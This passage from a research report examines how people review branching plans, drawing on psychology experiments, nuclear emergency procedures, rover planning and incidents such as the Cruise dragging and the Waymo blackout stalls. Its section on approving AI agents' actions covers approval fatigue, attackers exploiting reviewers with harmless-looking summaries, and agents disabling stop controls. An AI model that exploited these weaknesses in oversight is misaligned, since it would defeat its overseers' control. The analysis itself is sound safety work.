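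One group answered directly. The other two first had to draw example paths on the map, all obeying the rules. They needed three winning paths to approve the rules or one losing path to reject them. For one of these two groups, a program checked every path and refused any that broke the rules.

The group that simply answered got 62% right and took about 20 minutes. Those who drew paths without feedback got 66% right in 36 minutes, and those who drew them with feedback got 67% right in 40 minutes. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so doubling the time had no clear benefit. These scores were higher than the 45% in the earlier experiment, but people were also more likely to guess correctly because they had two answers to choose from instead of three.

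The drawings help explain why the extra work did so little. Without feedback, 34% of the paths that people drew broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. When the rules permitted a loss, people who wrongly approved them were more likely than people who rightly rejected them to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules, but those paths didn't include the losing one. Some people who rightly rejected the rules gave a losing path that the rules did not permit.

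Unlike the first experiment, this one found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules. The evidence that people tend to approve rules is therefore weaker than the evidence that their accuracy is low.

Adding reviewers might help, but not by much at this level of accuracy. If three people each judge 65% of cases correctly and make independent mistakes, a majority vote will be right 72% of the time. If they all overlook the same kind of path, the vote may be no better than one person's judgement.

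One participant reasoned like the challenger in a safety game, imagining that the robot wanted to be caught and looking for a way it could manage this within the rules. If there was none, the participant checked whether the robot could still run out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or recruiting people who already do so for a living, such as lawyers and forensic accountants. They also suggest having a program find paths that only just obey the rules and show them to the reviewer. The search methods that testers use on collision avoidance systems could also find such paths.

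### Layouts and summaries

Computer scientists often recommend formal rules partly because people can read them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, the family of notations that includes STL. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

In their own experiment, participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. They preferred the English text, but the layout didn't significantly affect how often they were right. Neither did the length of the rules or how deeply they were nested, though all of the rules were fairly short. The difficulty therefore can't have come only from unfamiliar symbols, because the English version had none.

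English may even introduce mistakes. In the 1990s Rick Vinter and colleagues studied computer scientists trained in Z, another formal notation. When a specification referred to real-world things, they tended to fall back on everyday reasoning instead of following the logic. A reviewer who reads "if the box is warm, repack it" may similarly assume that workers should not repack a cold box, although the sentence doesn't imply that.

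Layout can matter more when people use a plan than when they check it. In 1973 Patricia Wright and Fraser Reid compared ordinary prose, short sentences, a flow chart and a table as ways to present complicated rules. Prose did worst when people had the rules in front of them, and the best alternative depended on how hard the problems were. Participants started with a particular case and looked up what to do, as a clinic worker with a warm box would, and a good table makes the right row easy to find. A reviewer has to find a case for which the table gives the wrong instruction. A clear layout makes each row easier to read, but it does not show which rows might be wrong.

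A policy stored as a neural network has no rows to read, so a reviewer may have to watch it act. In 2018 Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, a program that summarises a policy's behaviour. It runs the policy in simulation and selects the moments when the choice of action matters most, according to the policy's own estimates of how well each action will turn out. In their experiment, people who watched these summaries assessed the abilities of game-playing agents more accurately than people who watched simpler summaries.

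A summary like this helps a reviewer decide which of two policies is better, but it can leave out the behaviour a safety reviewer needs to see. As with random testing, the simulated runs may not contain a rare mistake. More runs would help with that, but not if the policy misjudges the situation. Suppose a policy for the medicine plan treats a frozen box as an ordinary cold one. The policy doesn't rate that moment as important, so nothing leads the program to include it in the summary. Even if the summary does include it, the reviewer will see a worker sending on what appears to be a cold box.

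### Noticing that a branch is missing

All of these tasks gave people a complete description of the game. In practice, a reviewer may also need to notice what the description leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with fault trees, diagrams that group the things that could go wrong into branches. Their trees listed reasons a car might fail to start. They varied which reasons the trees included and how the trees grouped them, and measured how this affected people's estimates of each branch's share of the failures.

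Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to branches missing from a tree diagram of possible failures. Suppose people who see a full tree attribute 25% of failures to the battery, 20% to the fuel system and 5% to "all other problems". People who see only a tree without the battery and fuel system should then attribute about 50% to "all other problems". In the experiments, people instead spread much of the missing share over the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to what was missing, even though they knew that car batteries go flat.

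When the researchers split one of the remaining branches into two, people judged the same problems to be more important. Adding detail to the tree made little difference. A planner who lists road accidents and breakdowns separately but puts every refrigeration problem under one heading might therefore unintentionally lead a reviewer to worry too much about the road.

These participants were estimating how common different failures were, not deciding whether to approve a plan. But reviewers have to make the same kind of estimate whenever a plan ends with a fallback rule. In the medicine plan, "stop and ask" covers every problem without its own branch, as "all other problems" does in the tree. If the plan has no branch for a failed temperature logger or a two-day delay, a reviewer who doesn't notice the gap will expect workers to use the fallback only occasionally. The reviewer may then approve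 a plan in which the person workers are supposed to call is available for only an hour a day.

The result also suggests having reviewers list the outcomes they expect before they see the plan, and then compare their lists with the planner's. If they read the planner's list first, it may shape their idea of what can happen. The comparison would reveal a missing outcome only if at least one reviewer had thought of it. The health workers who concentrated for years on keeping vaccines cold enough would probably have left freezing off their own lists too.

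### Deciding before the outcome is known

With a contingent plan, people commit themselves before they know which branch will apply. Anyone who would choose the same action on every branch should also choose it without knowing the branch, according to what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle.

In 1992 Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported that people often violate this principle. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos describe the original experiment and later attempts to repeat it in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*. Tversky and Shafir asked 98 people to imagine that they had just taken a gamble with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100, and could now take it again. If they had won the first time, 69% accepted the second gamble, and if they had lost, 59% did. Only 36% accepted when they did not yet know the result of the first gamble.

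The same people answered all three questions, with a week or more between them. If they had reasoned through the two possibilities, the last figure should have been about 64%, between the first two. In a second version, separate groups of 71 people answered one question each, and the results were almost the same (69%, 57% and 38%). Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner tried four versions in 2001, including one with real money, and found no significant effect in any of them. In 2007 Lambdin and Burdsal argued that only people who accepted the second gamble both after a win and after a loss were relevant, and that the effect might still exist among them.

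Broekaert and colleagues object that this treats each answer as a fixed preference, when people's choices vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose someone accepts the second gamble 70% of the time, whatever they know about the first. The chance that they accept after a win, accept after a loss and refuse when the result is unknown is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 15%. A researcher who counts this pattern as a violation will therefore find some violations even among people whose willingness to gamble never changes.

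Their own experiment varied the order of the questions and had 822 participants who passed its attention checks. Participants who began with questions where the result of an earlier gamble was unknown accepted those gambles more often than the ones with known results, the opposite of the original finding. Those who began with known results showed no disjunction effect as a group. The effect did appear among the more cautious of them, who sometimes refused a gamble even when there was no earlier one to consider. The less cautious showed no effect in either direction.

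The result from Tversky and Shafir's other problem has replicated better. In that problem, students waiting for an exam result could buy a cheap holiday. Most would buy it if they had passed and also if they had failed, but many of those who didn't yet know would pay a fee to postpone the decision until they knew the result. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study by Ziano and colleagues with 890 participants, which replicated the holiday result but not the gambling result. The holiday effect was somewhat larger than in the original (0.30 compared with 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1).

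These people were making imaginary choices for themselves, with one uncertain event and two outcomes, not reviewing a plan. The gambling results are too inconsistent to predict whether a reviewer would be too cautious or too bold about a plan with unknown outcomes, but they suggest that a reviewer who considers each branch before the whole plan may reach a different verdict from one who starts with the whole plan.

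The holiday result applies more directly, because plans can contain the same mistake. Suppose a worker has to hold a box of medicine for three hours while a laboratory tests the coolant, and then sends it on regardless of the result. If nobody uses the result later, the test only delays the medicine. A reviewer who is thinking about the uncertainty may still find the test prudent, but reading the instructions for the two results side by side would show that they are the same.

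### Approving plans from a language model

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju asked 248 people to review actual plans. The participants worked with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, a language model that is now several generations old. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday requests, then carried it out in a simulation. The plans had steps and sub-steps but no branches. The researchers chose the requests so that three of the plans were correct and three were flawed.

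In two of the four groups, participants read each plan but could not change it, then said whether they trusted it to give a correct result. The table shows the range across these two groups and how often the assistant succeeded when nobody intervened at any stage.

| Request | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Success without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
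| Check and pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the flawed plans about as often as the correct ones. The currency plan is the clearest example. The customer wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of the transactions. Participants had learned about this restriction in a tutorial, yet at least 80% in each group trusted the plan. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

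He and colleagues counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, which is a little harsh for the credit card request. That plan contained errors, but the assistant usually succeeded, so people had good reason to expect a correct result. They had no such reason to trust the other two flawed plans, which failed more often than they succeeded.

The other two groups could edit the plans, and most of their members did so at least once. Editing raised success on the currency request from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but it also damaged correct plans. For the alarms, success without later intervention fell from 95% to 75% when participants could edit the plan beforehand. Reviewers who can't tell good plans from bad ones will sometimes make a good one worse, so an organisation that treats corrections as a sign of careful review may be rewarding harmful edits.

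The plan for the trip to Japan looked complete but was missing a decision. One step was to select an itinerary from those the assistant had found, and the assistant often picked one that did not match the request. The right choice depended on the search results, so this step was a branch point, but the plan had no rule for it. A contingent plan could have included a rule to accept an itinerary only if it had every stop the customer wanted, and to ask the customer if none did.

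Two of the groups could also approve or change each action as the assistant carried out the plan. Among people who had not been able to edit the plan, this raised the share who got a correct result on the Japan trip from 6% to 23%. Some people did not notice that the itinerary conflicted with the request. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. People in this experiment could intervene at every step, but they often let the mistake through.

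Automatic checks could take over part of the work of reviewing plans. In 2025 Christine Lee and other researchers tested VeriPlan, which lets users state rules for a language model's plan and has a program check the plan against them. Their 12 participants rated the quality of the plans and the system as a whole higher when these features were available. Such ratings are weak evidence that people would catch a bad plan, because participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* readily trusted flawed ones. The rules also have to be right, and people in the capture-the-flag experiments had trouble judging rules.

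None of these experiments had people review a branching plan from a planner more capable than themselves. GPT-3.5's mistakes were simple enough for an attentive reader to find by comparing the plan with the request and the list of available actions. The researchers could score the participants only because they knew which plans were flawed. If a planner understood the task better than the researchers did, they might have to insert flaws into its plans themselves, and the results would then show how well people find the kinds of flaws the researchers could think of.

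## How organisations check the branching procedures they rely on

Organisations relied on branching procedures long before anyone measured how well people review them. Some limit or reorganise the branches so that there is less to check. Others translate the procedure into a form a computer can check, or split one large approval into several small ones.

### Limiting the branches in a rover's plan

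A Mars rover's daily plan has to allow for uncertainty about how long each task will take, how much energy it will use and exactly where the rover will end up. A plan with a response to every combination would be enormous. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2003), Nicolas Meuleau and David Smith of NASA's Ames Research Center explained why rover plans had to stay simple. Scientists and mission staff needed to understand and modify them, and engineers had to simulate each one quickly, using detailed models of sunlight, energy, temperature, terrain and the rover's movements. Small plans also used less of the rover's memory and radio bandwidth.

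Meuleau and Smith therefore looked for the best plan with at most *k* branch points on any path. Planning programs often work backwards from the end, finding the best action for each state and then for the states one step earlier. A limit on branching makes this harder because, as in Bonet's theorems, the plan between branch points has to suit every state the rover might be in. The best sequence of actions for all those states together may not be the best for any one of them.

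The method uses a separate copy of the problem for each number of branch points the rover can have left, from *k* down to zero. Within a copy, the rover acts without observing its situation. A special action, which takes no time, lets it observe and moves it to the copy with one fewer branch point. In the last copy no branch points are left, so the rest of the plan is linear. The program solves that copy first, uses the results to solve the one before it, and works back to the copy with *k* branch points.

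They tested the program on a game with two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 6 points and opening the tiger's door loses 10. After either, the game starts again with the tiger in a new random position. The best three-step plan with no branch points is to listen three times, which loses 3 points. With one branch point, the player can act on one of the sounds and gain 1.6 points on average. With two branch points on each path, the player listens twice, then opens a door if both sounds indicate the same position and listens again if they don't, which gains 1.855 points on average.

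The first branch point therefore adds 4.6 points and the second about a quarter of a point, so a reviewer who is short of time could reasonably leave out the second. But the same limit can greatly reduce the score of a slightly longer plan. If the game lasts four steps, the player has time to listen and open a door twice. A plan with two branch points then scores 5.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a plan with one, and the second branch point adds as much as the first.

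One way to limit the number of branches in a plan is to apply a penalty for every observation and raise it until few enough branches remain. Meuleau and Smith explain why this can give a poor plan. The penalty applies only if the rover reaches the branch point, so the planner tends to put branch points in situations that are unlikely to occur, where they may be of little use.

Restricting a plan's branches to single cut-offs, such as "if the battery is above 40%", makes the search much shorter. If an instrument can give eight readings, there are 127 ways to divide them into two groups, but only seven ways to do it with a single cut-off. A cut-off is also easier to read than a list of unrelated values. Even so, Meuleau and Smith thought that real rover problems were often too large for an exact method. They intended theirs for small problems, where it could show how close faster, approximate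 planners came to the best plan.

When a plan can have only a limited number of branches, planners have to choose which outcomes get one. In 1997 Nilufer Onder and Martha Pollack proposed choosing them by multiplying the probability of each failure by the value of the goals that would be lost without a response to it. Suppose a truck is late on 20% of journeys, which costs the clinic the equivalent of $10, and its cooling unit breaks on 1%, which spoils medicine worth $5,000. The expected losses are $2 and $50, so the broken cooling unit should get the branch even though it is much rarer. A planner who doesn't know that freezing can ruin vaccines will leave that loss out of the calculation.

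### Keying actions to symptoms

A rover in an unexpected situation can often stop and wait for instructions from Earth, but a nuclear reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after shutdown, and somebody has to keep removing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1985 review, *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions*, describes how plants used to prepare for emergencies. Each plant had a list of possible events from its safety report and a procedure for each one, so the operators first had to work out which event had occurred.

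The list consisted mainly of single failures. Experience and simulator tests showed that operators also had to deal with several failures at once, with equipment that did not respond as expected and with their own mistaken diagnoses. Covering such cases makes the list grow very quickly. Twenty possible failures can occur in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which they happen.

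After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the nuclear industry moved towards procedures that start from what the instruments show. If the steam generators are short of water, for example, the operators restore the supply, whatever caused the shortage. The IAEA explains that operators generally don't need to know which events have happened, or in what order, to decide what to do next. The same condition lets a reviewer check states instead of paths. The reviewer then has a finite number of plant states that call for different actions to check, rather than an endless number of combinations of events that might be worth adding.

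The tree is much smaller if the procedures treat each safety function separately. Suppose there are six functions, such as removing heat, and each can be working, threatened or lost. Six separate procedures need 18 entries in total, while a table of every combination needs 3⁶ = 729. Separate procedures are far easier to review, but restoring one function may make another worse, so operators also need to know which function takes priority.

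The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2002), adopted the same principle in a draft plan for reviewing emergency procedures. It asked any plant that did not use generic guidelines to submit steps that would work without a diagnosis of the specific event.

If the operators know which pipe has burst, instructions for that pipe will probably work better than general ones. The IAEA therefore recommends having both. In one country, operators followed the procedure for the event they had diagnosed while a technical adviser monitored the overall state of the plant and ordered them to change to the general procedure if certain limits were crossed. The two sets of instructions can contradict each other, so reviewers have to check for that too.

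*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* warns that very different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators who look at only a few symptoms may respond ineffectively. The average temperature that hid freezing conditions on a route in Nepal has the same weakness. The review proposes drawing trees of possible accidents that include the operators' own actions, so that analysts can look for such cases in advance.

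### Emergencies that the procedures did not fit

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, filmed crews from two nuclear plants in training simulators and analysed 38 runs of four difficult scenarios. In two of the scenarios, water leaked from the reactor's main cooling circuit into a separate heat-removal system. In the other two, the plant lost the water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and a relief valve was also leaking.

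One of the plants had a procedure for the very leak its crews faced. They could switch to it if they found radiation in a neighbouring building when they reached a certain step. But the researchers had timed the radiation to appear only after the crews had passed that step, and they could not go back to it under the rules. Of the nine crews analysed, eight had no permitted route to the instructions they needed. Six had reached the step too early, and two had taken a route that never passed through it.

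A reviewer could have read both the step and the leak procedure without finding anything wrong, because the problem was in the timing. Catching it required asking whether the radiation could appear after the step at which the crew was supposed to look for it. Seven of the nine crews decided to close off the leaking system, five of them based on their own diagnosis, and three crews looked up the leak procedure on their own initiative.

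Two crews had trouble reaching the procedure for cooling down the plant. One kept switching between two other procedures. The other had not met the written conditions for moving on, but its supervisor decided to do so anyway.

Another step required crews to check whether the steam pressure was "stable or increasing". Falling pressure can mean a broken steam line, but pressure also falls when a crew is cooling the plant on purpose. In one scenario, six crews reached this step with falling pressure during a deliberate cooldown. Read literally, the step required them to return to step 1, but five of them treated the pressure as stable and continued, as their training allowed. One shift supervisor said, "I would call that stable based on the parameters."

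In the scenario where crews restored the lost water supply, they then had to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the supply off again. Most crews noticed and skipped those steps. They did less well when the written guidance left a decision to them. A note in one procedure let them start a safety system early if conditions "degraded". Starting it would have helped with the leaking valve but might have delayed the recovery of the water supply. Most crews did not realise they had a choice, and most let conditions get worse until they reached a limit for which the instructions were more explicit.

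In each scenario, at least one crew, or about 10% of those taking part, failed to identify the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues point out that the plant remained safe, and that crews who followed the procedures to the letter would eventually have prevented severe damage to the reactor core even with a wrong diagnosis, though conditions would have deteriorated considerably first. The 10% figure applies only to scenarios that the researchers had made difficult, so it is a poor guide to how often crews would struggle in ordinary emergencies.

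Roth and colleagues think the plants could have fixed some of these gaps by adding more instructions. For example, one step in the other leak scenario required crews to find a leak without saying how. Writing a procedure that works for every possible timing of the symptoms would be much harder.

### Why a good record is weak evidence

Real emergencies are too rare to show how often such procedures fail. Suppose 100 plants each have one serious emergency every ten years, and in one decade all 100 emergencies are handled well. The 3/*n* bound on the failure rate is then 3%. If a particular branch is needed in 1% of emergencies, there is a 37% chance that nobody used it in that decade.

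Successful cases can also hide mistakes in a procedure. The crews that interpreted "stable" loosely and those that skipped the harmful steps got good results because they didn't follow the text literally. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the written steps were sound. A new crew, or a computer program that followed the same text exactly, could then get worse results, even though the procedure had a perfect record.

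Inspectors can look for such problems before an accident happens. The NRC examined emergency procedures at 28 plants and published the lessons, according to its *Task HF4*. Simulators let trainers practise branches that rarely occur, but an instructor won't set an exercise on a combination of failures they have never thought of.

### Translating written protocols into formal models

An experienced crew can work out what a word like "stable" means in a procedure because it knows why the step is there. Before a computer can check the procedure, someone has to replace such words with exact conditions, and doing so often shows that the text can be read in more than one way.

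Medical researchers have tried to verify treatment protocols, which tell doctors what to do as test results come in. In 2006 Annette ten Teije and colleagues reported on two real protocols, one for jaundice in newborns and one for diabetes. They translated both into Asbru, a language for describing treatment plans, and then into logic, so that a theorem prover could check whether they had certain properties. The team considered ambiguity and incompleteness common in medical protocols, and translating these two revealed such problems before the team had proved anything.

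In the medicine delivery, an instruction to discard a box "after three warm readings" could mean three in total or three in a row. On a journey with ten checkpoints, 968 of the 1,024 paths have at least three warm readings, but only 520 have three in a row. Two conscientious workers could therefore treat the box differently on 448 paths. A translator has to choose between the two meanings, but a reviewer may settle on one without noticing the other.

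A program can then look for gaps, as SOTERIA does with an agent's plan. Such a program would report that instructions for 2–8 °C and for anything above 8 °C don't cover temperatures below 2 °C. But it would find no gap between "cold" and "warm" if the translator had defined "cold" as everything that is not warm.

Translating a treatment protocol into formal logic takes time from both doctors and logicians. If the logicians resolve an ambiguity without asking a doctor, they may prove properties of a protocol that no doctor intended. Each revision of the protocol also requires revising the formal version and repeating the proofs.

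### Approving an agent's work in stages

Many software agents built on language models have no fixed procedure, because they choose their next steps as they go. Their developers often have the user approve a plan at the start, or particular actions along the way. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reviewed these practices in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of priorities for AI safety research.

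Some argue that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex tasks, so an agent should stop for a human decision at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the next action is. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four reasons to require approval: the stakes are high, the action is irreversible, the agent is behaving unusually, or the user has set a limit. An agent in charge of a medicine delivery could choose between two roads by itself but would need permission to throw a box away.

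Approval at a later stage is easier in one respect, because the reviewer knows what has happened so far. A reviewer at checkpoint 6 has to consider only the readings that occurred, rather than all 64 combinations that a reviewer approving the whole delivery in advance would have to consider for the first six checkpoints. But by then the agent may have made an irreversible mistake, such as driving past the last cold room, which may not have looked risky enough to need approval.

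Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to present these decisions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and it refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation or hand control to a person, who can change the details of the action or supply missing information. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool.

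A reviewer who sees too many requests may stop reading them. In submissions to a US government consultation, both Anthropic and Perplexity identified this approval fatigue as a serious weakness. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. A user who always clicks "yes" will approve a harmful one only once every ten days on average, and so gets little warning that the habit is dangerous. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this, either by wearing reviewers down or by giving them harmless-looking summaries. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. This reduces the number of requests, but the reviewer then depends on the program that selects the actions.

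Anthropic's measurements of how people use its agents, as reported by Bengio and colleagues, suggest that experienced users let the agent act without asking more often than beginners do, but also interrupt it more often. Bengio and colleagues also report that the agents check in more as tasks become more complex. Experienced users seem to have replaced some of their approvals with monitoring. The measurements do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

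The companion report also recommends relaxing the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for actions the agent has carried out many times, but a general record of success is weak evidence about rare branches. If a branch comes up once in 10,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that an agent's first 1,000 tasks didn't include it. An organisation that removes all approvals after 1,000 good results may be trusting the agent with situations it has never faced. It would be safer to relax approvals for one type of action at a time and keep them for irreversible actions.

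### Making a fallback rule work

All of these practices leave some situations without a specific instruction, so they need a fallback rule. "Stop and ask" works well if nothing gets worse during the wait. But a box with two hours of ice left keeps getting warmer, so the worker also needs to know what to do while waiting for an answer, such as finding a refrigerator. Similarly, the general procedures in nuclear plants let operators protect the reactor before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

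Stopping a software agent halfway through a task can also cause harm, for example if it has deleted the old copy of a file but not yet saved the new one. Bengio and colleagues describe more gradual responses, in which the agent might stop, refer the decision to a person or try again with a revised plan, depending on the problem. IBM's proposed framework begins by slowing the agent down and cutting off its access to sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases. Google Cloud recommends grouping actions so that a person can undo a whole group at once. The agent must also be unable to disable any stop control.

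People must also recognise when to use the fallback. The nuclear crews who could act if conditions "degraded" mostly waited for a more definite signal, and a worker who may call for help "if anything seems wrong" might also wait. An instruction such as "Call if the reading is missing or below 2 °C" is clearer, and a reviewer can check whether anyone will be there to answer. But a precise trigger covers only what the plan's writers thought to measure, so workers still need permission to stop for reasons the plan doesn't list.

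## Failures on branches that nobody had examined

A failure in real use can expose a branch that nobody reviewed or an outcome that the model left out. Investigators can ask whether the situation was in the model, whether anyone had reviewed or tested the response, how people noticed the problem, and what they changed. The answers differ considerably between a spacecraft in 1999, two fleets of driverless cars in San Francisco, and AI agents that broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026.

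### A spacecraft program that stopped to wait for itself

In May 1999 NASA put an AI program called the Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft on its way to an asteroid. Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands, but they gave the Remote Agent goals instead. One part of the program made plans on board, a second part, called the Executive, carried them out, and a third diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

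In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999), Nayak, Bernard and colleagues describe how they prepared the Remote Agent for flight. They used fast, simple simulators to run hundreds of variations, and a more realistic one to try the most likely problems. On the most realistic equipment, where ten tests could take four weeks, they ran little more than the expected course of events. They found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months.

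The Remote Agent took control on a Monday. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the agent had not switched off the ion engine as expected. The spacecraft was healthy, but the Executive had stopped. Two of its threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal from the other.

The mistake was in a two-step loop. A thread checked whether a new signal had arrived and, if none had, went to sleep until the next one. If a signal arrived after the check but before the thread fell asleep, the thread missed it. The other thread could not continue without a reply, so both waited forever. This had never happened in thousands of earlier runs on the ground, because the signal had to arrive in the very short gap between the two steps. A programmer can prevent the error by blocking interruptions during that gap.

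NASA researchers had already found the same mistake in another part of the Executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues analysed that part in 1997 with a model checker, a program that examines every possible order of events in a model, and described the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They spent about 12 person-weeks turning 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. The model checker then searched up to 200,000 states in at most about 20 seconds. It led them to five errors, four of which arose when tasks interrupted one another in an unexpected order. In one of them, a task could end without giving up its claim on a piece of equipment such as the camera, and another was the gap between checking and sleeping.

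The code that failed in flight was written after the 1997 analysis had ended. The researchers were evaluating the method and had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole Executive. As a result, nobody had examined the order of events that caused the deadlock, although the program allowed it.

The flight team found the cause by Tuesday afternoon. They wrote a correction and a new six-hour plan to complete the experiment, and tested both overnight. The mission's managers accepted the plan but refused the correction because they thought it had not been tested enough. They considered the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. On Friday the Remote Agent achieved its remaining objectives with the mistake still in place.

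In the second run, other software on the spacecraft failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so the Remote Agent stopped its start-up commands and continued with an incorrect description of the spacecraft. The discrepancy turned out to be harmless, and Nayak and colleagues explain that the situation was outside the experiment's scope.

### A car that misclassified a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

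Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the software had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and been wrong about the car's own position. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) adds that the car had tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle correctly before the impact. Cruise acknowledged that the car had treated the collision as a side impact and pulled forward. The software could have responded suitably with an emergency stop, but the car followed a different branch.

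A reviewer who read only the instruction to pull over after a light side impact would probably approve it, because it gets the car out of traffic. The reviewer would see the danger only by asking what happens if the software misclassifies a collision and the car pulls over when it should have stayed put. The car could drag somebody, which is worse than blocking a lane by stopping unnecessarily. Even if the software classified 999 out of 1,000 collisions correctly, the harm from the one error might outweigh the benefit of clearing the road after the others.

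The collision software was almost two years old. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, published a recall notice that dates it from October 2021 and covers 950 vehicles. It is harder to establish how Cruise had reviewed the response. Cruise (2024) filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with California's regulators, but that investigation concerned the company's dealings with officials and left its safety processes to engineers. Exponent's own analysis runs to 86 pages and is public only in redacted form (Koopman, 2024).

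The car's software did not recognise what had happened, but according to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. In those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. In most of the meetings, the staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended the company's permit.

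Cruise then recalled its cars. Krisher (2023) reported that the new software would keep a car stationary in similar cases. The nuclear industry made a comparable change after Three Mile Island by adopting instructions that work without a correct diagnosis. But if a car stays where it is, someone else has to decide what it should do next.

### Hundreds of cars asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go, and wait for an answer. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

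According to Waymo's filing to its state regulator (2026), 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some traffic lights had gone dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

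The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without help. In over 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but they appear to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

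The company's account suggests that a response acceptable for one car failed when many cars gave it at once. Suppose ten remote workers need 30 seconds for each request, and so can answer 20 a minute between them. If 15 requests arrive each minute, they can keep up. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Because each car is doing what it did in the smaller power cuts, testers who sent one car through a dark junction thousands of times would never see the problem.

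A larger fleet usually makes the remote workers' workload steadier, because the cars need help at different times for different reasons, but during a power cut they all need help at once for the same reason. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some of the waiting cars were also blocking others, so remote workers might have to release particular cars first. This can be difficult when each car is handled separately.

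The city's own fallback, telephoning Waymo, had problems the same evening. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires.

Philip Koopman, who wrote the paper on the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. If so, a reviewer who examined only the cars' decisions would have missed it. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. A company director told a city hearing that Waymo studies the demand for help and can add operators, but its representatives would not tell the supervisors how many staff it had added.

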